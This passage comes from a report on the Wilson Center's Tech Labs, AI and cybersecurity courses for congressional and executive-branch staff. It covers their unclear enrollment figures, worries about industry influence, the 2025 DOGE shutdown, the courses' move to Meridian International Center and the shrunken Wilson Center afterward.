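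The growth in the total is harder to explain. In March 2023 the center reported "800+ Labs alumni", and a year later the Wilson Center's *Budget Justification for the Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) gave "1000+". If the figures are taken literally, the total rose by about 200 in each of the next two years, which would take eight full courses a year. But the center's timetable for July to December 2024 had only three courses, two of them for people who had already taken one.

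These are round numbers with a plus sign, so the real increases may have been smaller than 200. Online courses may also have taken more than 25 people, and the center may have counted people twice if they took both the cybersecurity and AI courses. The budget documents give the number of "alumni", who had to attend five sessions, while the 2025 figure covers people who "participated". The total of 1,200 is best read as a rough count of places filled, which may be higher than the number of people who completed a course.

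These figures don't measure learning, and the Wilson Center does not seem to have published any evaluation of the Tech Labs, such as a test before and after the course or a later survey of participants' work. It did publish praise from participants. In the 2020 announcement, one named Allison called the AI Lab "some of the best training I've ever received" and praised the size of the group, the experts and the chance to meet people. Another, Ryan, said the course had helped his office decide which AI matters to prioritize and whether to sponsor AI bills.

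Ryan's comment is the closest thing to evidence that the courses affected legislation. But he didn't name a bill or say how the office would have decided without the course. The center also chose both comments for a press release, and it withheld the participants' last names because the course was off the record.

The center could have learned more about the courses' effects at fairly low cost. Places were limited and admission was competitive, so it could have chosen at random among equally good applicants, then asked them all the same questions a year later to see whether those who took the course knew more than those who didn't. Showing an effect on law would still have been difficult, because an aide's advice is private and is only one of many influences on a member's vote.

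### Outside influence on what staff learn

The Tech Labs drew their instructors from companies, government and non-profits. People new to a subject have trouble noticing what a speaker leaves out. This is a problem for any course taught by outsiders, especially when some work for companies that the students may help regulate. Contact with such instructors was part of the appeal, and Ryan also praised the chance to meet "key actors in this space".

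AI companies have good reason to want this kind of contact. Educating Congress has become one of the industry's main goals in Washington, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, and lawmakers rely on lobbyists' expertise because think tanks and universities struggle to keep up with the technology. Some of this education takes place on sponsored trips, such as those congressional staff took to Google, Meta, Palantir and SpaceX during the August 2025 recess. Sludge's *Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break* (2025) reported that the agendas typically lacked watchdog groups to provide balance.

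The trips can come at a useful moment for the hosts. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that an industry non-profit flew a dozen aides to Austin as Congress prepared to consider AI legislation in 2026. The aides, some of whom worked for the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force, met executives and lobbyists from companies that wanted Congress to override state AI rules.

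Critics have made a similar complaint about charitable money. In October 2023, Fortune described a Politico report that Open Philanthropy, a funder with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention to AI's long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict companies sooner. Transformer's 2026 article on Congress's lack of AI knowledge presents independent expertise inside Congress, which the OTA once provided, as a way to rely less on both fellows and industry briefings.

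None of these complaints was about the Tech Labs. The Wilson Center addressed questions about its independence more generally in its budget requests to Congress, where it said that its congressional charter and federal funding safeguarded nonpartisan, fact-based research. It disclosed gifts of $1,000 or more on its website and asked its board, whose private members the president appoints, to approve any request for money from a foreign government. It advertised the Tech Labs as having "no aisles in our classrooms" and stressed the mix of speakers and of participants' views.

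This addresses worries about party politics better than worries about industry influence, since Democrats and Republicans can sit in the same room and hear the same company's view. Gift disclosures show who paid the center, but not who taught a session or what they said. The center's course pages described the instructors as "top technologists and scholars" without naming them. Keeping the sessions off the record probably helped staff ask basic questions without embarrassment, but it also kept outsiders from checking whether a critic had followed a company's speaker. Still, six sessions on different subjects gave the organizers more chances to balance the speakers than a day at one company's offices would have.

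Other organizations offer similar courses, and their ties to outside interests are sometimes easier to see. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, created AI 101, which offers on-demand workshops for congressional staff. It developed the material with guidance from Carnegie Mellon University and other academic institutions. Google is the lead financial sponsor, and the company's president of global affairs belongs to a council at the think tank. On-demand teaching can reach far more people than a class of 25, but staff can't question the speaker or meet people from other offices.

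A course from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, was the closest match in format. ITIF's *Tech Policy 202 Winter 2024 Educational Seminar Series* (2024) was free, open to congressional and executive branch staff, and gave a certificate to anyone who attended five of its six classes. ITIF analysts and other experts led the discussions.

Georgetown Law's course is much shorter, but its organizers publish more about it. Their *2025 Tech Foundations for Government Staff* (2025) lists the speakers at a two-day course that August and what each covered, so outsiders can judge the balance. The speakers included law professors, a lawyer from an AI company and researchers from advocacy groups, and one workshop was on how to see through AI hype.

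The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has run a six-week AI course for congressional staff since 2025. Its *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* calls the course nonpartisan but says it looks at AI through a "market-oriented lens". Participants discuss the institute's own research, and common themes include the benefits of competition and the dangers of government "picking winners and losers". The discussions are off the record, as they were at the Wilson Center, but staff know the course's point of view before they apply.

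## Funding, the 2025 shutdown and where the courses went

STIP had no legal standing of its own. The Wilson Center's managers had set it up under a 1968 law that doesn't mention technology policy, so whoever controlled the center could close the program without Congress's approval. Private donors paid for much of the center's work but had no control over whether it continued.

### A federal charter and mostly private money

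The center's charter, now part of Title 20 of the U.S. Code, placed it inside the Smithsonian Institution but gave it a separate board of 17 trustees. Seven sit on the board because of another job, such as secretary of state, librarian of Congress or head of the Smithsonian. The president appoints the other ten, nine of them from private life, and picks the chair and vice-chair from those nine.

Private trustees serve six-year terms, which should keep a new president from replacing them all at once. Three other seats belong to cabinet secretaries, who change with the administration. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump announced that he had fired Brian Hook, a private trustee and his former envoy on Iran, before Hook's term ended.

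The charter also lets the board raise private money. The Smithsonian holds the gifts, and the board decides how to spend them unless the donor has set conditions. A foundation that restricted its grant to one project still couldn't make the center keep the staff who ran it. The center also depended on the government for its offices, a rent-free wing of a federal building.

Congress gave the center $15 million for fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026). News reports put the federal share of the budget at about 30%. The share may have been a little higher, since $15 million is 36% of the $41.7 million the center spent in fiscal 2023, the latest year in ProPublica's summary of the center's tax filings, *Woodrow Wilson International Center For Scholars*.

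The same filings show that the center was already spending more than it raised. Its expenses rose from $29.4 million in fiscal 2021 to $41.2 million in fiscal 2022. Contributions were $22.1 million in 2022 and $28.3 million in 2023, and the center lost money on its investments in both years. Its net assets fell from $92.7 million in 2021 to $61.2 million in 2023. The center could have survived for a while without its appropriation, but only by shrinking.

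These totals cover the whole center, so they don't show what STIP cost. Of the program's known donors, Pew, Hewlett and the Peterson Foundation each supported a particular project. Corporate support is much harder to trace. ProPublica's summary doesn't name donors, so it can't show which companies, if any, paid for STIP's AI work or the AI Lab.

Trump's first budget proposal, in March 2017, would have ended the center's appropriation, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also called for ending it. Congress kept funding the center. In 2025 the administration instead cut the center's activities before Congress had voted on its next budget.

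### The order and the shutdown

Trump signed the order on March 14, 2025. *Continuing the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy* (2025), as published in the Federal Register, lists seven bodies, including the Wilson Center, the agency that supports museums and libraries, and the parent agency of Voice of America. Each had to eliminate, as far as the law allowed, any function that no statute required and reduce the rest to the legal minimum. The order made no exception for privately funded work.

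The head of each body had seven days to tell the White House budget office which of the body's functions the law required. The Wilson Center's deadline was 21 March, the day the Advanced AI Lab was due to start. The order also directed the budget office to reject later funding requests that went beyond that legal minimum.

Little changed in public for the next two weeks. Then, in the week of 31 March, a team from DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting group, arrived at the center. Mark Green, a former Republican congressman and the center's president since 2021, resigned on 1 April. A White House official said that he had "resigned voluntarily" and that Natasha Jacome, the center's vice president for external relations, would replace him.

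On Thursday 3 April, about 130 employees lost access to their email and went on paid leave, with dismissal expected to follow. Daily Sabah reported this in *Elon Musk's task force shuts down DC think tank Wilson Center*, a Reuters story based largely on New York Times reporting. Fellows also received termination notices. A discussion of wildlife trafficking in Latin America planned for that day did not take place, according to *Inside Trump's takedown of a prominent DC think tank* (Bravender, 2025).

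Five posts remained: the president, two federal employees and two researchers on fellowships. The Times described these as positions that the charter mandated, but the charter's clauses on staff don't set a number of employees or fellows. They allow the board to appoint scholars, a director and whatever other officers it needs, and they exempt the director and two officers from the usual federal hiring rules. Keeping five posts was therefore one interpretation of the legal minimum, and the center later employed more people under the same order.

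In an email to its supporters that April, the Wilson Center (2025) confirmed that it was "no longer continuing with planned Wilson Center programming and activities". It would keep "a few fellowships" to meet its legal mandate. Before the cuts, it had advertised 150 resident scholars a year.

### The case for the cuts and the reply

The administration argued mainly from cost. In a fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Continues the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy* (2025), the White House promised to save taxpayers' money and end programs that lacked "measurable results". The fact sheet included no findings specific to the Wilson Center. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly told the Daily Caller News Foundation that Washington didn't need another think tank to create "fake jobs for fake 'experts'" at public expense.

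In *USIP, the Wilson Center, and the Politics of Wrecking*, the political scientist Paul Staniland (2025) replied that such closures saved little and destroyed expertise. On cost, he cited a report commissioned by the United States Institute of Peace, which DOGE had also dismantled. The report was mostly finished, so stopping it could save little money. At the Wilson Center, he pointed to the loss of analysts who explained Asia to the public, and he expected the center's Cold War history project to end. Kramer (2025) also described his dismay at the order in *A Tribute to the Woodrow Wilson Center*, one of several pieces that a historians' newsletter commissioned about that project.

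Staniland was right that the savings were small, since even ending the whole appropriation would have saved only $15 million a year. In November 2026, the website, which he thought the center might delete, still offered past publications and a link to the center's digital archive.

Kelly's complaint about duplication is partly justified for the Tech Labs, because other Washington organizations offered AI courses to the same staff. But duplication is a reason to withdraw federal money, and the order stopped work regardless of who paid for it. To end only the subsidy, the administration could have given the center time to find private money for the courses or hand them to someone else. The center had published no evaluation it could have used to answer the charge about measurable results.

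The Times also reported that the center would return private donations. It was unclear at the time what would happen to the endowment. In November 2025 the Kennan Institute, the center's program on Russia and its neighbors, became an independent non-profit and took its remaining endowment with it. The latest audited accounts on the Wilson Center's *990 Forms/Budgets* page are for fiscal 2023, so they don't show how much money went back to donors or what happened to the rest of the endowment.

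### The interrupted courses

The shutdown came one day before the third session of the Advanced AI Lab. The Wilson Center had scheduled sessions for 21 and 28 March, 4, 11 and 25 April, and 2 May. If the instructors followed the published order, participants had covered the most capable models and AI safety but would have missed the other four topics.

The center's email didn't mention the Tech Labs by name, but it ended all planned programming, and almost everybody who could have run the last four sessions was on leave. Those sessions are very unlikely to have taken place at the Wilson Center. In that case, nobody in the group could have qualified for the center's alumni network, which required attending five sessions, unless somebody waived the rule or arranged replacement sessions.

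The summer courses never ran. Applications for the congressional AI Lab had opened on 31 March, the Monday of the week DOGE arrived, for a course starting on 16 May. The executive branch version was to follow on 25 July, with applications opening in June. The center's timetable still showed an "Apply now" notice for congressional staff after the program had closed. Staff who had hoped to take a course that summer had to wait for another organization to offer one.

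### The Tech Labs at Meridian

The March 2025 order did not list the Meridian International Center, which hired Kellee Wicker, STIP's last director, as vice president of its Center for Technology, Innovation, and Space. That center is one of six at Meridian, which cover subjects from corporate diplomacy to sport. On 14 October 2025, Meridian held a reception to welcome the Tech Labs to its programs.

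Meridian held the event with SeedAI, a non-profit that works on AI policy. Elizabeth Newbury, who had moved to SeedAI after directing STIP's Serious Games Initiative, also attended. The guests included former participants and officials from the State Department, the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency. Two of STIP's senior staff were therefore still connected with the courses, which probably made it easier to restart them with the same format and many of the same contacts.

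Meridian International Center's *The Meridian Tech Labs* now lists four courses. The AI Lab covers much the same subjects as before. The Advanced AI Lab includes testing AI models on realistic problems. The Cybersecurity Lab, which was missing from the Wilson Center's last timetable, is back. The fourth course, the Diplomatic AI Lab, is new.

The standard courses are still free and the same length, and participants must meet the same attendance rule to earn a certificate. Applicants must send a résumé, and Meridian strongly encourages a letter of recommendation. Sessions are in person in Washington unless Meridian announces otherwise, whereas the Wilson Center had taught partly online. Meeting in person should help participants get to know one another, but it makes the courses much less practical for federal employees who work elsewhere in the country.

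Meridian International Center scheduled the latest Advanced AI Lab for six Friday afternoons between 25 September and 6 November 2026, at a shared office for civic groups in downtown Washington. Meridian added the economic effects of AI, which were not a separate topic in the 2025 course.

The Diplomatic AI Lab is a bigger change, because it opens the Tech Labs to people who don't work for the US government. Embassy staff and employees of multilateral organizations can apply. Meridian International Center designed the two-day pilot for mid-level and senior diplomats. Applications are due by 18 September 2026, and participants must attend both days. Meridian offered a limited number of travel stipends to people from outside the Washington area, which makes this course easier to attend than the others.

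The diplomatic course concentrates on how AI works and on AI safety, which had one session in the 2025 advanced course. Meridian stresses that the course is meant to help diplomats understand the technology, not to train them to use AI tools. That is sensible for people who may negotiate international rules on AI and need to know, for example, whether a government could check that a developer had kept a promise about testing. Two days is enough to introduce such topics, but it gives participants little chance to try an idea at work and come back with questions, as they can in a six-week course.

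Meridian describes its technology center as a "neutral, trusted platform" but also as one that "protects U.S. interests". Both descriptions can suit a course for American officials, but they are harder to reconcile when the participants represent other governments, some of which may disagree with Washington about export controls or open models. Publishing the speakers' names and the syllabus would help diplomats judge how neutral the course is.

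Meridian advertises 1,500 alumni of the Tech Labs. Most of them must have taken the courses at the Wilson Center, which had counted more than 1,200 participants by early 2025. The other 300 or so would fill 12 courses if Meridian kept to the Wilson Center's limit of 25. That would be a lot of courses for a program that stopped in April 2025 and that Meridian welcomed only in October. Rounding or a different way of counting could explain part of the increase, since Meridian uses 1,500 both for "alumni" and for government staff the program has "helped".

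Meridian's page on the courses doesn't name a funder, but the organization has corporate partners for other AI events. In October 2025, it worked with the chipmaker Nvidia on a conference about national AI capacity, described in Meridian International Center's *Global AI Futures with NVIDIA*. Meridian International Center's *Space at the Table* (2025) advertised a private dinner that same month, supported by Amazon. Meridian trustee Teresa Carlson, who gave a toast at the Tech Labs reception with Wicker, is president of the General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of a venture capital firm.

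Meridian works closely with companies that have a large stake in AI policy, and the Tech Labs' participants include people who write and enforce that policy. None of this shows that a company pays for the labs or influences what they teach, but a list of the courses' funders would let participants take any conflict of interest into account. Meridian International Center's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) has a chapter on supporters of the whole organization, which is less useful to an aide who wants to know who paid for a particular class.

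### The reduced Wilson Center

The Wilson Center survived because its charter was an act of Congress, which an executive order can't repeal. Trump requested no money for it for fiscal 2026. The appropriations committees of both chambers proposed $5 million instead, and Congress enacted that amount, a cut of two-thirds, in January 2026.

The White House budget office also gained more control over how the center spends the money. OpenOMB's *Salaries and Expenses, Woodrow Wilson International Center for S*, a record of the office's decisions on releasing the funds, shows that the center first had to submit a detailed spending plan. The plan had to include the number of fellowships and types of programming that federal money would support. Only basic costs such as computing, financial management and administration were exempt.

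The center began rebuilding in the second half of 2025 and chose four research areas: strategic competition, economic statecraft, emerging technology and regional studies. In September it appointed two former diplomats, David Hale and Philip Reeker, as distinguished fellows, according to *Think tank brings back fellows after Trump cuts* (Bravender, 2025). It now calls its technology area "Technology and Innovation" and lists AI and cybersecurity as subjects for its fellows.

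This is not a continuation of STIP. The Wilson Center's *Staff Team* page listed nine employees and a fundraising consultant in November 2026, and none had a job title that mentioned technology. Two employees ran the fellowships, two worked in finance and two raised money. The other three were Jacome and the vice presidents for global affairs and operations. Some outdated pages on the center's website still name Wicker as STIP's director. Any new work on AI will depend on which fellows the center chooses and how long they stay.

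The board has changed almost as much as the staff. The Wilson Center's *Board of Trustees* page listed 12 people that November, with David Mansdoerfer as acting chair. Only three, Nick Adams, Alan Rechtschaffen and the Smithsonian's Lonnie Bunch, also appeared in the tax filing for fiscal 2023. Marco Rubio held two of the 17 seats, as secretary of state and archivist of the United States. Three of the nine seats for private citizens appeared to be empty, and the president can fill them.

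The center still runs one course for congressional staff, but it covers foreign policy. In February 2026, Jacome announced the return of the Congressional Fellowship Program (Bravender 2026, *DOGE-targeted think tank restarts fellowships*). The first group, from March to May, had 29 fellows from members' offices and committees. The Wilson Center (2026) promised that the fall course would have equal numbers from Democratic and Republican offices.

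The program's format is close to that of the Tech Labs, including the five-session rule for a certificate. The Wilson Center's *Congressional Fellowship Program* page also describes a simulation that fellows from both parties work through together. The program had run for about a decade before the shutdown as the Foreign Policy Fellowship Program, and it probably gave Jane Harman the idea for the first cybersecurity lab.

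In fall 2026, congressional staff could not earn certificates from both successor courses. The Wilson Center's foreign policy course and Meridian's Advanced AI Lab met at overlapping times on four Fridays (25 September and 2, 23 and 30 October), so an aide enrolled in both would have missed too many sessions.
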